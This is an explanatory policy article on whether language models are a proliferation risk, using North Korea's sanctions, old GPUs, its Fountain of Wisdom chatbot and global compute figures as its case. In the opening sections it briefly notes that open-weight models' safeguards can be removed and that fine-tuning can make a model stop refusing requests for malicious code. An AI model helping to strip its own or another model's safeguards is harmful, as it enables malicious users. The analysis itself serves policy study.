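# Language models, North Korea and AI proliferation: how computing power and skilled people shape what states can build

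## What does it mean to call a language model a proliferation risk?

A large language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that can write, answer questions and program a computer. Newer models also work as agents, which means they pursue a goal over many steps, using software much as an office worker would. In arms control, proliferation means the spread of a dangerous capability, above all nuclear weapons, to actors that did not have it. Writers on AI policy borrowed the term because malicious users could do harm with a model that can find flaws in software or explain laboratory methods, and because software spreads easily.

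North Korea often appears in these debates as a comparison. In January 2026, the United States was moving to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell advanced processors to China. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called this "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" in an interview reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). The comparison fits North Korea poorly because the country already has nuclear weapons.

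North Korea has about 26 million people and one of the poorest and most closed economies in Asia. Most citizens can reach only a domestic computer network, and the state reserves the internet for officials, some researchers and people who work for it. Between 2006 and 2017 it tested six nuclear devices, and outside analysts now estimate that it has dozens of warheads. The UN Security Council responded to the tests with sanctions that ban most of its exports, cap its oil imports and block most sales of machinery to it, including computers. The state makes up part of the shortfall through theft. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of states that took over sanctions reporting after a Russian veto ended the UN's expert panel in 2024, counted $2.8 billion stolen from cryptocurrency companies between January 2024 and September 2025. *Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI*, a report by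 the security firm Recorded Future, cites the same total across more than 40 heists and says the MSMT tied the proceeds to North Korea's weapons programmes.

### How a model is made, and who can hold it

A language model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight. During training, the network repeatedly predicts something, usually the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the predictions slightly better. After an enormous number of adjustments, the weights hold what the model has learned. A finished model is in practice a very large file of numbers, and anyone who has the file and a suitable machine can run the model without its maker's help.

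Training happens mostly on GPUs, chips that do many multiplications at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than a hundred experts wrote for policymakers, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, for data, specialised staff and computing power. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. A single answer costs little, but the total cost grows with use, and recent models improve their answers by working through intermediate steps first, which takes more computing. A shortage of chips therefore limits a state after training too. Fine-tuning, which comes between training and inference, is the further training of an existing model on a small, chosen set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, while someone else might fine-tune it to stop refusing requests for malicious code.

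A language model is closed if its developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet. The developer can then monitor what customers ask, refuse some requests and shut accounts. It gives up those powers if it publishes the weights, which makes the model open-weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody can recall an open-weight model, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can use it where no one is monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. It also argues that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must cover what the model can do after a malicious user fine-tunes it.

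### Three meanings of proliferation

People who call language models a proliferation risk can mean any of three things.

People who call a language model a proliferation risk may mean that a state gains the ability to build advanced AI with its own chips, researchers and data. Export controls aim to prevent this. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) observes that "non-proliferation" in AI governance typically refers to chips, and proposes widening the term to include weights, algorithms and training data.

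People who call a language model a proliferation risk may mean that it lets a state use AI that others built. The state doesn't need a laboratory for this, or, in the simplest case, even a modern GPU.

Calling a language model a proliferation risk may also mean that it helps a state make weapons or pay for them. In this sense, the weapons proliferate rather than the model. The usual measure is uplift, which is what an actor can do with a model beyond what it could do without one.

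A state can build AI that does not help its weapons program, and it can get such help from AI built elsewhere. A country could train a respectable model and learn nothing from it about missiles. A hacker could use a foreign company's chatbot to help steal money that pays for a missile, even if his government has no serious AI of its own. An argument about whether chip controls work may therefore be right about building AI but wrong about using it.

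Building and using also shade into each other. A state that wants language models can do five things, each harder than the one before:

1. Use a hosted model. The user sends requests to a company's service and the company's machines do the work. This takes an internet connection and an account, and the company can cut it off.
2. Run a downloaded model. The weights cost nothing, but the state has to supply the machine. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, fills about 4 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. One with a trillion weights fills about 500 gigabytes at the same precision and needs a server with several data-centre GPUs.
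3. Fine-tune a downloaded model. This also takes a set of examples, someone who knows the technique, and usually more memory than inference does.
4. Train a model of its own. Engineers start from random weights and need a large body of text and enough GPUs to work through it. The range is wide, since a student can train a very small model on one machine.
5. Train a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at the time. This is where the hundreds of millions of dollars go.

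A state that stole the weights of a closed model would still have to run them, just as it would with a downloaded model, though the stolen model would be better. Difficulty is also a poor guide to harm. Recorded Future argues that North Korea does not need to win any AI race, and that making its existing thefts 20 to 30 per cent more productive would be enough. The firm offers no measurement to support that range, but if the guess is close to right, the easiest items on the list matter most for North Korea.

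### Chips as uranium, weights as blueprints

The best-known case for treating AI like nuclear technology is "Superintelligence Strategy", a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (formerly of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then of the data company Scale AI). Much of it is about deterrence between great powers, which the authors expect to sabotage each other's attempts to build superhuman AI. A separate part is about keeping dangerous AI away from "rogue actors". Hendrycks (2025) summarised its three methods for doing so in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*.

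One way to limit AI proliferation is to treat high-end chips like fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium needed to make a bomb. States would keep records of who owns each chip, inspect data centres, punish smuggling and build in features that reveal a chip's location. A second is to guard the weights of the most advanced models as states guard other sensitive information, such as secret bomb designs. The third is to have AI companies detect and block malicious use, as firms selling synthetic DNA screen their orders for known pathogens.

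The reasoning has some force. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) had already observed that an advanced model requires advanced chips, much as a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and that few actors control the supply of either input. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* adds that, under most plausible rules, an actor who wants an AI to carry out forbidden research would need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable model, so a government can block the attempt by denying either one. The same paper cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which makes information about nuclear weapon design secret by default, as a precedent for controlling ideas.

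The nuclear comparison fails most plainly for model weights. A thief can make a thousand copies of a stolen weights file while the owner keeps the original, whereas stealing enough plutonium for one bomb yields only one bomb. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the limits of the analogy, along with the fact that chips give off no radiation for a border detector to pick up. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that even some advocates of chip controls acknowledge that publicly releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

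Chips are a closer match to uranium, though they are mass-produced commercial goods. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), published by AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no input that a group of suppliers can really withhold. They grant that one Taiwanese company dominates the production of the most advanced chips and depends on one Dutch company for its machines, but they expect this to change. They also point to large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and note that better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware. In the interview *Jensen Huang* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel put the uranium comparison to Huang, the head of Nvidia, who called it lousy and said that China can make such chips itself. Patel replied that founders of Chinese AI companies complain of too little computing power.

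Huang sells the chips, so his view deserves less weight, and more importantly, this dispute is about China. North Korea has no industry that could produce an advanced GPU, which makes chips a better chokepoint against it than against almost any other country. But customs officers who would notice 100,000 GPUs on their way to Pyongyang could easily miss a crate of eight, which is enough to run many downloadable models.

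Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, describes the general form of this problem in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, a direct reply to the paper. She separates two aims a government may have. One is to limit who can train the best model of the day, which keeps getting more expensive to train. The other is to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from everyone dangerous, but the cost of any fixed ability falls fast once somebody has reached it. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb shrank every year. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. In AI, she writes, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years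 later.

Toner still thinks export controls on chips are a realistic way to limit how many players can build clusters of the size that frontier training needs, perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips. To counter misuse, she would treat the delay before an ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer" in which defenders prepare. On her distinction, chip controls can plausibly keep North Korea from training a frontier model but can do much less to stop it from running last year's models.

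In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that to enforce non-proliferation in earnest, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even ordinary paid access to capable ones, through licences that give officials lasting power over what companies may release. They would put the effort into resilience instead, with better defences for hospitals, power grids and other targets, whoever the attacker is. They also write that adversaries, especially nation-states, can match frontier capabilities within months. That may be true of China, but it is too broad, because a state without the chips or the engineers can match those capabilities only by downloading models that others have published, and it depends on them continuing to publish.

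Local use is a further difficulty because nuclear safeguards depend on inspectors having something to examine. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that once a strong model runs on a user's own hardware, with no connection to a company's data centre, outsiders can no longer detect misuse or enforce refusals. The article makes this point about terrorists, but it applies at least as strongly to a closed state.

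Horowitz and Kahn make another objection, which may apply to North Korea more than they intended. Nuclear weapons are close to all or nothing, since even a crude, old bomb transforms a state's position. The value of AI comes in degrees, as with engines or electricity, and a crude, old model changes very little. North Korea crossed the nuclear threshold two decades ago. Language models could help it do more of what it already does, but non-proliferation policy was not developed to assess how much more.

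In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics of their plan for deterrence between great powers, but barely address the objections to non-proliferation. They call the parallel with nuclear deterrence pedagogical and base their case on features of AI itself. Hatz defends the analogy better, arguing that a comparison can be useful without being close and that discovering why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself instructive. Some of the works she reviews also argue that inspectors could verify limits on AI if they focused on chips rather than software. Recorded Future, less cautiously, treats North Korea as proof that non-proliferation is the right frame, and wants governments to make access to AI a sanctions category, as they did with missile technology.

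It is unclear whether "Superintelligence Strategy" was written with actors like North Korea in mind. The paper proposes denying large amounts of computing power to rogue states and non-state actors, but the motive it gives is mostly terrorism, because terrorists, unlike states, are hard to deter. It also recommends that AI companies concentrate on security good enough to stop non-state attackers and insiders, and describes protection against the most capable states as daunting and arguably much less crucial. North Korea falls between these groups. Other states can deter it from using its weapons, but nobody has deterred it from stealing, and its hackers are professionals backed by a government, so security designed to stop terrorists may not stop them.

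The plan also assumes that the great powers would cooperate because each would want to know where the chips are, just as the United States wants Russia to keep track of its own fissile material. In 2024 Russia used its veto to end the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. That vote was not about AI chips, but Russia would have kept the panel if it wanted a close watch on what reaches North Korea.

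## What AI has North Korea built, and on what machines?

North Korean researchers have worked on AI since the 1990s, but for most of that time they built programs that recognise things, and only recently programs that write. Their best-known early product is Eunbyul ("Silver Star"), which plays the board game Go. It dates from 1998, according to *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*, a 2024 survey by 38 North, a US think tank that follows the country. Go programs of that period searched through possible moves using rules that programmers had written by hand, so Eunbyul has little in common with a modern language model. Neural networks were appearing in the country's journals at about the same time. The oldest paper in the survey's notes, from 1997, uses a very simple one to compress data.

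Researchers later applied machine learning to practical problems, such as forecasting air pollution and drought, monitoring vibration in hydroelectric turbines and, during the COVID-19 pandemic, judging whether people were wearing masks properly. Two nuclear scientists at Kim Il Sung University, the country's leading university, published a method for arranging fuel rods in a power reactor so that none of them overheats. They used a genetic algorithm, which starts with many candidate layouts, combines the best ones, makes random changes and repeats. Work like this doesn't need many GPUs.

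The state began to organise the field in 2013, when it set up an Artificial Intelligence Research Institute under the bureau in charge of the information industry. A full ministry took over the bureau's work in 2021, partly, according to 38 North, because rival agencies had refused to cooperate. In 2019 the government added "informatization" to the economic article of the constitution, and state media declared data more valuable than gold and crude oil. Foreign databases show very little North Korean AI research. Daum's *Despite ban, North Korea's global AI collaborations grow* counts 161 North Korean AI publications between 2017 and 2023, against roughly 860,000 from China and 511,000 from the United States. The count leaves out North Korea's domestic journals, so the true figure is higher, though hardly by enough to change the comparison.

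The products that followed are mostly for identifying people. In 2020 a Pyongyang company launched two smartphones, the Jindallae ("Azalea") 6 and 7, which it advertised as recognising fingerprints, voices, faces and text. The Yalu River Technology Development Company sells security cameras with built-in neural networks and claims partners in more than 20 countries. The Stimson Center's *Digital Surveillance in North Korea* (2024) covers the same company under its Korean name, Amnokgang, along with face recognition at Pyongyang's Sunan airport. The Center found that work on fingerprint recognition in the late 1990s led to work on faces and number plates, and that the state is now collecting the data it would need for a national biometric database. A state website claimed "dozens of types" of AI at the 28th national IT exhibition, according to NK News' *Facial, voice recognition software on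 display at North Korean IT exhibit*.

Face recognition takes little computing power. A network turns a photograph into a short list of numbers and compares it with the lists on file, and a network with a few million weights can do this well. Even a small chatbot has about a thousand times as many weights. A country can therefore become quite good at watching its citizens without getting much closer to building a language model.

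### Fountain of Wisdom

*Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* (NK Insider, 2024) reported that South Korean intelligence experts thought the North was exploring its own generative AI, meaning AI that produces text or images. In February 2025, a North Korean propaganda outlet released a video of scholars learning about ChatGPT (Jung, 2025, *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use*). In June 2026, researchers at the State Academy of Sciences published a paper on a language model they had trained themselves. It was a scaled-down version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, trained on Korean text as part of a system for reading handwriting. The system's image software often can't distinguish between two similar letters, so the language model is used to identify which one makes a likelier word.

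North Korea displayed the chatbot four months later, from 19 to 30 October 2026, at the National Exhibition of IT Successes in Pyongyang, under the name "AI Service System 1.0, Fountain of Wisdom". Ryongnamsan TV, an educational channel, showed it on 17 November, and analysts at 38 North studied the footage. *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (Dunya News, 2026), a Reuters story, gives their main findings. Kim Il Sung University's Artificial Intelligence Technology Research Institute built the system with Phurunhanul Trading, a Pyongyang software company. It translates and answers questions about science and technology in Korean or English. The developers did not disclose what hardware it runs on.

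The chatbot's on-screen notice begins, "Only questions related to science and technology may be asked," in the 38 North translation quoted in Harrison Dupré's *North Korea Deploys Its Own AI Chatbot* (2026). It also forbids political and "uncultured" questions and makes the user alone responsible for any malicious use. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea unveils AI chatbot, but puts ideological control before innovation* (2026) points out that the country's law against reactionary thought and culture also uses the term "uncultured," so the warning is serious.

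Besides the warning, the developers appear from the footage to have used a classifier, a separate program that sorts each question before the language model receives it. The system answers only questions that the classifier labels as factual knowledge. This is a sensible design for censorship, since blocking a question is much easier than ensuring that a language model never writes a sentence the censor would object to.

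North Korea presents all this as its own achievement. *North Korea shows off 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot* (Morales, 2026) quotes the phrase "development of our style generative AI model". 38 North thinks the developers more likely took an open-weight model from an American or Chinese laboratory, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. The Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a South Korean research institute with ties to the country's intelligence service, reached the same view in a brief of 26 November. The fullest account of that brief is *INSS "북한 AI '지혜의 샘', 해외모델 개조했을 것"* (박 [Park], 2026), published by ZDNet Korea.

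INSS gives two reasons to think that the developers adapted a foreign model. First, INSS calculates that training a conversational model from scratch would take North Korean researchers decades on the four old graphics cards that their papers describe. The only language model they are known to have trained from scratch is the small one for handwriting. Second, the developers put a filter in front of the model, which they would want if it were foreign. A foreign model would have learned from a great deal of text that Pyongyang bans, including South Korean websites, and further training on North Korean text would not erase it.

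The filter is weak evidence, as INSS concedes, because a government this strict might put the same filter on a model it had trained itself. The argument from the computing power needed for training is much stronger, though it assumes that the published papers give a fair picture of the country's machines. The fluent English also fits the use of a model like Gemma or Qwen, which already handles both Korean and English. A team starting from North Korean text would have to collect a large English library as well.

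The state's phrase "our style" may not contradict this, because in North Korean usage it describes something fitted to the country's own conditions, and not every part need be domestic. Red Star, the country's operating system, is a version of Linux, which programmers around the world wrote and gave away. North Korean developers changed its appearance and added tools that track users' files. If Fountain of Wisdom is built on Qwen or Gemma, they have done much the same again. Outsiders have only a television report so far, but one who could use the model could probably check this in a few minutes, since adapted models tend to keep the original's vocabulary and sometimes output its name in response to questions about who made them.

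It is also unclear how good the chatbot is. It did not make the exhibition's list of the ten best products, which INSS takes as a hint that it may be unfinished. INSS also suspects a propaganda motive, because the ruling party's latest congress had named AI as an emerging industry and officials needed something to show in the first year of the new five-year plan. Kim Min-jung, who directs the institute's technology centre, told Radio Free Asia that the state wants to satisfy people's curiosity inside a system it controls, before they turn to foreign media. Both explanations could be true. INSS expects schools and universities to get the chatbot first, probably only for science and engineering.

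### The graphics cards in the papers

Most of what outsiders know about North Korea's AI hardware comes from papers published by North Korean researchers. Machine learning researchers normally report what hardware they trained their models on, and analysts in Seoul read the North Korean papers for these details.

INSS published its first study of this kind, on North Korean research into images and speech, in November 2025. MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025) lists the topics as facial recognition, tracking several moving objects at once, speech synthesis and accent analysis. The North Korean researchers had concentrated on lightweight methods that need little power and data. INSS concluded that the work posed growing military and cyber risks.

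The press took up the last point. *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto* (Patrick) presents the study as a story about graphics cards that could speed up cryptocurrency theft. The study is good evidence of what North Korean laboratories work on, but much weaker evidence about crime. A paper on face recognition from a mathematics institute does not show that any hacker has used the result, and a thief who wants a fake voice can download better software for free.

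Patrick's article, like several others, also calls the card a "GeForce RTX 2700", a model Nvidia has never sold. Nvidia's cards of that generation are the 2060, 2070 and 2080, and INSS's brief of November 2026, as Park reports it, refers to an RTX 2070. Somebody almost certainly swapped two digits, and other outlets copied the mistake.

INSS published a follow-up in June 2026. According to *North Korea uses older Nvidia, Qualcomm tech to boost AI capabilities*, an NK News summary on Ground News, INSS found that North Korea was relying on older Nvidia cards and on chips from Qualcomm, whose processors are common in phones and other small devices. It judged that the country could make some progress in military, surveillance and cyber uses without advanced AI infrastructure. The Qualcomm chips suit the lightweight methods described in the first study, because a camera that recognises faces by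 itself needs a small, efficient processor and no data centre.

According to the November 2026 brief, North Korean researchers usually trained models on one to four Nvidia cards that had been on the market for five to nine years. A 2022 paper from Kim Il Sung University and a 2025 paper from the State Academy's mathematics institute mark the ends of that range. An earlier Daily NK article, *North Korea releases details about development of real-time license plate recognition technology*, mentions an even older card. It also describes researchers who ran deep learning on ordinary processors, apparently because they had no suitable graphics cards.

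| Nvidia card | Released | Memory | Where it turned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 980 | 2014 | 4 GB | Laboratories at Kim Il Sung University |
| Tesla P100 | 2016 | 12 or 16 GB | One card, mathematics institute, 2025 paper |
| Titan XP | 2017 | 12 GB | Four cards, Kim Il Sung University, 2022 paper |
| RTX 2070 | 2018 | 8 GB | Named as training equipment in a North Korean paper |

The P100 is the only one of these that Nvidia designed for data centres; the others are cards for gamers and enthusiasts. A card's memory limits which models it can run, and a current data-centre GPU has well over 100 gigabytes. Still, a single Titan XP could run a small, compressed version of Gemma or Qwen for a few users at a time. Nothing the footage shows of Fountain of Wisdom requires better machines than the ones in the papers. Serving a whole country's students would take more computing power, and 38 North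 expects the lack of large data centres to make it harder to deploy the most advanced models.

The papers show what some civilian researchers used, so they establish only a minimum for what North Korea has. Laboratories that work for the army or the intelligence service have good reason not to publish, and the state might keep better machines for them. Still, the papers suggest that good GPUs are scarce enough that the country's best-known civilian researchers do without them. The university and the academy are its leading scientific institutions, and a mathematician there with access to a newer card would presumably not have trained on one from 2016.

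### The rules, and who watches them

None of the UN resolutions on North Korea mentions AI, but they restrict it indirectly through limits on goods and people. Resolution 2270, of March 2016, bans the transfer of any item, except food and medicine, that could directly help North Korea's armed forces improve their operational capabilities, and it leaves each government to decide which items qualify. Resolution 2321, of November 2016, suspends most scientific cooperation. Resolution 2397, of December 2017, has the broadest rule on hardware. It bans sales of industrial machinery and electrical equipment, defined by customs chapters that include computers, computer parts and loose chips. The ban applies regardless of computing power, so it covers a single gaming card as well as a server full of the newest GPUs.

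US export controls are similarly broad. The arguments over which Nvidia chips may go to China are about performance thresholds, but for North Korea the Export Administration Regulations require a licence for practically everything except food and medicine. The rules also apply to American goods that are already abroad, so a trader in a third country who legally buys a US-controlled card and sends it on to Pyongyang still breaks American law.

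The Moscow Times' *North Korea Seeks AI Collaboration With Russia* (2025) quotes Kim Kwang Hyok, who directs an AI institute at Kim Il Sung University, calling AI "a core area under UN Security Council sanctions" and complaining of significant obstacles to cooperation. He has an obvious interest in blaming sanctions for slow progress, and he was speaking to a pro-Pyongyang outlet. But his complaint is consistent with the age of the graphics cards his colleagues use.

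From 2009, a UN panel of experts investigated sanctions violations and reported to the Security Council. Its members included Chinese and Russian nationals, which made the panel slow and sometimes timid but also made its findings hard to dismiss as Western propaganda. A Russian veto closed the panel in March 2024, but the sanctions' bans on computers still bind every UN member, including Russia.

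The MSMT, which eleven states including the United States, South Korea and Japan set up that October, does some of the same work. Its first two reports covered North Korea's military dealings with Russia and its cybercrime. The team can publish what its members' intelligence services know without Russia's consent. But it has no UN mandate, and its members don't include China or Russia, the only countries besides South Korea that share a land border with North Korea. A card that crosses the bridge from the Chinese city of Dandong, for example, passes through Chinese customs.

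### Ways round

The RTX 2070 is the clearest evidence that North Korea still gets foreign hardware. The other three cards in the table went on sale before December 2017, so North Korea could have obtained them before Resolution 2397 imposed the UN ban, though supplying them may have broken American law. Nvidia released the 2070 ten months after the resolution. Whoever brought one into North Korea broke the ban, and the researchers who used it felt safe enough to name it in a paper.

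Nobody has documented how the hardware reached North Korea. A trader could have bought it second-hand in a Chinese electronics market, or a diplomat or returning worker could have carried it home in a suitcase. No customs service can search for single objects of that size, so the route hardly matters for a few cards. Smuggling on a larger scale is only a suspicion. Some of the Nvidia chips that traders smuggle into China could go on to North Korea, but INSS's studies describe old cards, one or four at a time. Russia is another possible source. Its June 2024 agreement with North Korea mentions AI, according to NK Insider, and the two countries already trade in weapons. But the agreement doesn't show that Russia will supply GPUs, which it has trouble buying for itself.

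38 North worries most that North Korea will rent computing power. Cloud companies rent out powerful GPUs over the internet by the hour, so only data has to cross a border. The 2024 survey lists Google's and Microsoft's services among those that provide complete environments for building AI. A North Korean engineer in China could rent chips that his government could never import, train or adapt a model on them, and send home only the finished weights. American sanctions prohibit US companies from selling almost any service to North Korea, including cloud computing, but a company can only refuse customers it recognises as North Korean. Thousands of North Korean IT workers already take remote technology jobs abroad under false names and send their pay to the state, and people with that experience would not find it hard to open a cloud account.

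The survey presents this as a risk and gives no example. Its evidence is indirect. Ri Jonghyok, a researcher at Kim Il Sung University, had published on transfer learning, which includes fine-tuning. 38 North reasoned that a ready-made foreign model could reach Pyongyang by email or through a cloud service, and that controls on physical goods would not catch it. It recommended that cloud companies screen new customers more carefully. If the analysts are right about Fountain of Wisdom, the warning about ready-made models came true within three years, by the even simpler route of a public download. The warning about rented GPUs is reasonable but has not been confirmed. Renting suits small jobs better than large training runs, which are expensive and last for weeks, giving the provider time to notice odd payments.

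INSS goes further, arguing from the chatbot that North Korea can now produce conversational AI without high-performance chips. It also argues that governments must rethink sanctions aimed mainly at keeping chips out, because export controls do not cover published models. The argument about sanctions is sound, but the claim about North Korea's abilities depends on what "produce" means. If the developers adapted a foreign model, they have shown that they can use one, but the chip ban may still be keeping them from making one.

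Missiles offer a useful comparison. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces the components of weapons found in war zones, reported in October 2026 that it had identified counterfeit parts in North Korean missiles. A manufacturer with access to authorised dealers has little reason to buy fakes, so the fakes suggest that sanctions push North Korea's buyers towards brokers who charge more, deliver worse goods and sometimes cheat them. Sanctions did not, however, stop the factories from building the missiles.

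Some of this also applies to GPUs. A buyer who wants hundreds of data-centre chips has to go through the same sort of broker, without a warranty or technical support. Fakes are less of a danger, because a buyer can test a card's speed in minutes, while a bad missile component may go unnoticed until launch. The bigger difference is that a graphics card can last a decade, while every missile North Korea fires uses up its electronics. The missile factories must therefore keep buying parts, and each purchase gives investigators another chance to detect the trade. One smuggled shipment of graphics cards could supply a small laboratory for years, which is enough for recognising faces or running a modest chatbot. The use of a single P100 in a 2025 paper from a national mathematics institute is more direct evidence than any missile part that sanctions are working against projects that need thousands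 of chips at once.

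## How much computing power does a leading model need, and which states have it?

The amount of arithmetic that goes into training a language model follows from a short rule. Engineers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

"Parameters" is another name for the weights. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads, usually a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 is the number of operations per weight per token. Two are used to predict the next token, as the network multiplies each weight by an incoming number and adds the product to a running total. About four more are used when the training algorithm works backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed to the error.

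Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Such a model keeps most of its weights in separate groups, and a small router picks a few groups for each token while the others sit idle. Only the active weights count in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is an old model by now, but its makers published the necessary figures. It has 671 billion weights, uses 37 billion of them for any one token, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

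6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek also reported that the training run took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to satisfy the export rules of the time. This gives a way to check the result. Dividing the total number of operations by the GPU-hours gives about 330 trillion useful operations per chip per second (330 teraFLOP per second). That is well below the advertised speed, as usual, because chips spend much of a training run waiting for data. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run cost $5.6 million. Many people took this for the cost of creating DeepSeek-V3, although DeepSeek had said that the figure left out earlier research and experiments.

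The rule covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to good answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer at Anthropic, warns that pretraining scores don't capture this second stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predict text almost equally well but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. The Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart (机器之心) reproduced the paper's figures in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

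### The cost of a frontier run

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public databases on AI computing, lists the training of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 150 times as much computation as training DeepSeek-V3 took, and at DeepSeek's cost per operation it would have cost about $850 million. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that the largest run drew over 100 megawatts, roughly the consumption of a small city.

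According to Epoch AI (2026), the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost has grown 3.5-fold a year. On that trend, some model should have passed Grok 4's training compute long ago, and perhaps one has, since most leading companies no longer publish these numbers. Anthropic did publish its figures in December 2026, and they were lower than many outsiders had assumed. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that were the most capable at the time, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and many took far less. At DeepSeek's rates, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $170 million and requires 35,000 chips for 100 days.

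Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI computing on the forum LessWrong, guessed there that Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and that the company's next big model will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. He inferred these figures from prices and published charts, so they could be off by a factor of several.

A single training run is also a small part of what a leading company spends. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost less than 2 per cent of that. Serving customers takes a good share of the rest, and so does research, because developers test many training recipes at small scale before committing to a large run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas calls such experiments essential. Grok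 4 may show why. It was trained on more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller rivals, and some observers suspect that xAI lacked the others' improvements in method.

### Who has the chips

Analysts measure different chips against Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, and count them in H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the annual AI Index, counts 17.1 million of these worldwide and finds that the total has more than tripled each year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to divide them by country. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18 per cent.

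An older Epoch AI count, from May 2025, covered only large clusters and put the United States' share at about three-quarters and China's at 15 per cent. The two counts measure different things, so the lower Chinese figure does not prove a decline. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster data as lower bounds because China reveals little about its facilities. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling allows a rough cross-check. Its median estimate is that traders smuggled 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, which it puts at about a third of the country's total. China would then have had around 2 million, or 12 per cent of Stanford's world figure.

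National shares can obscure who controls the machines. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone uses 10 to 15 per cent of the world total, about as much as all of China has.

The gap is wider still between the largest single sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares a Huawei campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count the cooling units on and around each Horinger building, which let them estimate how much heat the equipment gives off and therefore how much electricity it can use. They inferred from Huawei's sales over time which chips probably filled the racks, and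 estimated that the site has 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C does about three-quarters of the work of an H100.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for the computers | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 2.1 kW | 0.85 kW |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $79,000 | $32,000 |

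The first three rows come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and *Colossus 2* (2026), and the last two follow by division. The estimate for Horinger is uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of that range is an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power. Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The largest AI data centre in the world had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, according to Epoch AI's list of record holders, so China's best sites are now about where the American record stood two years earlier.

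### Why the division is so uneven

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia designs most of them. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines for making them. Huawei designs its own chips, but in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect it to produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, because its chips are slower and it can make fewer of them.

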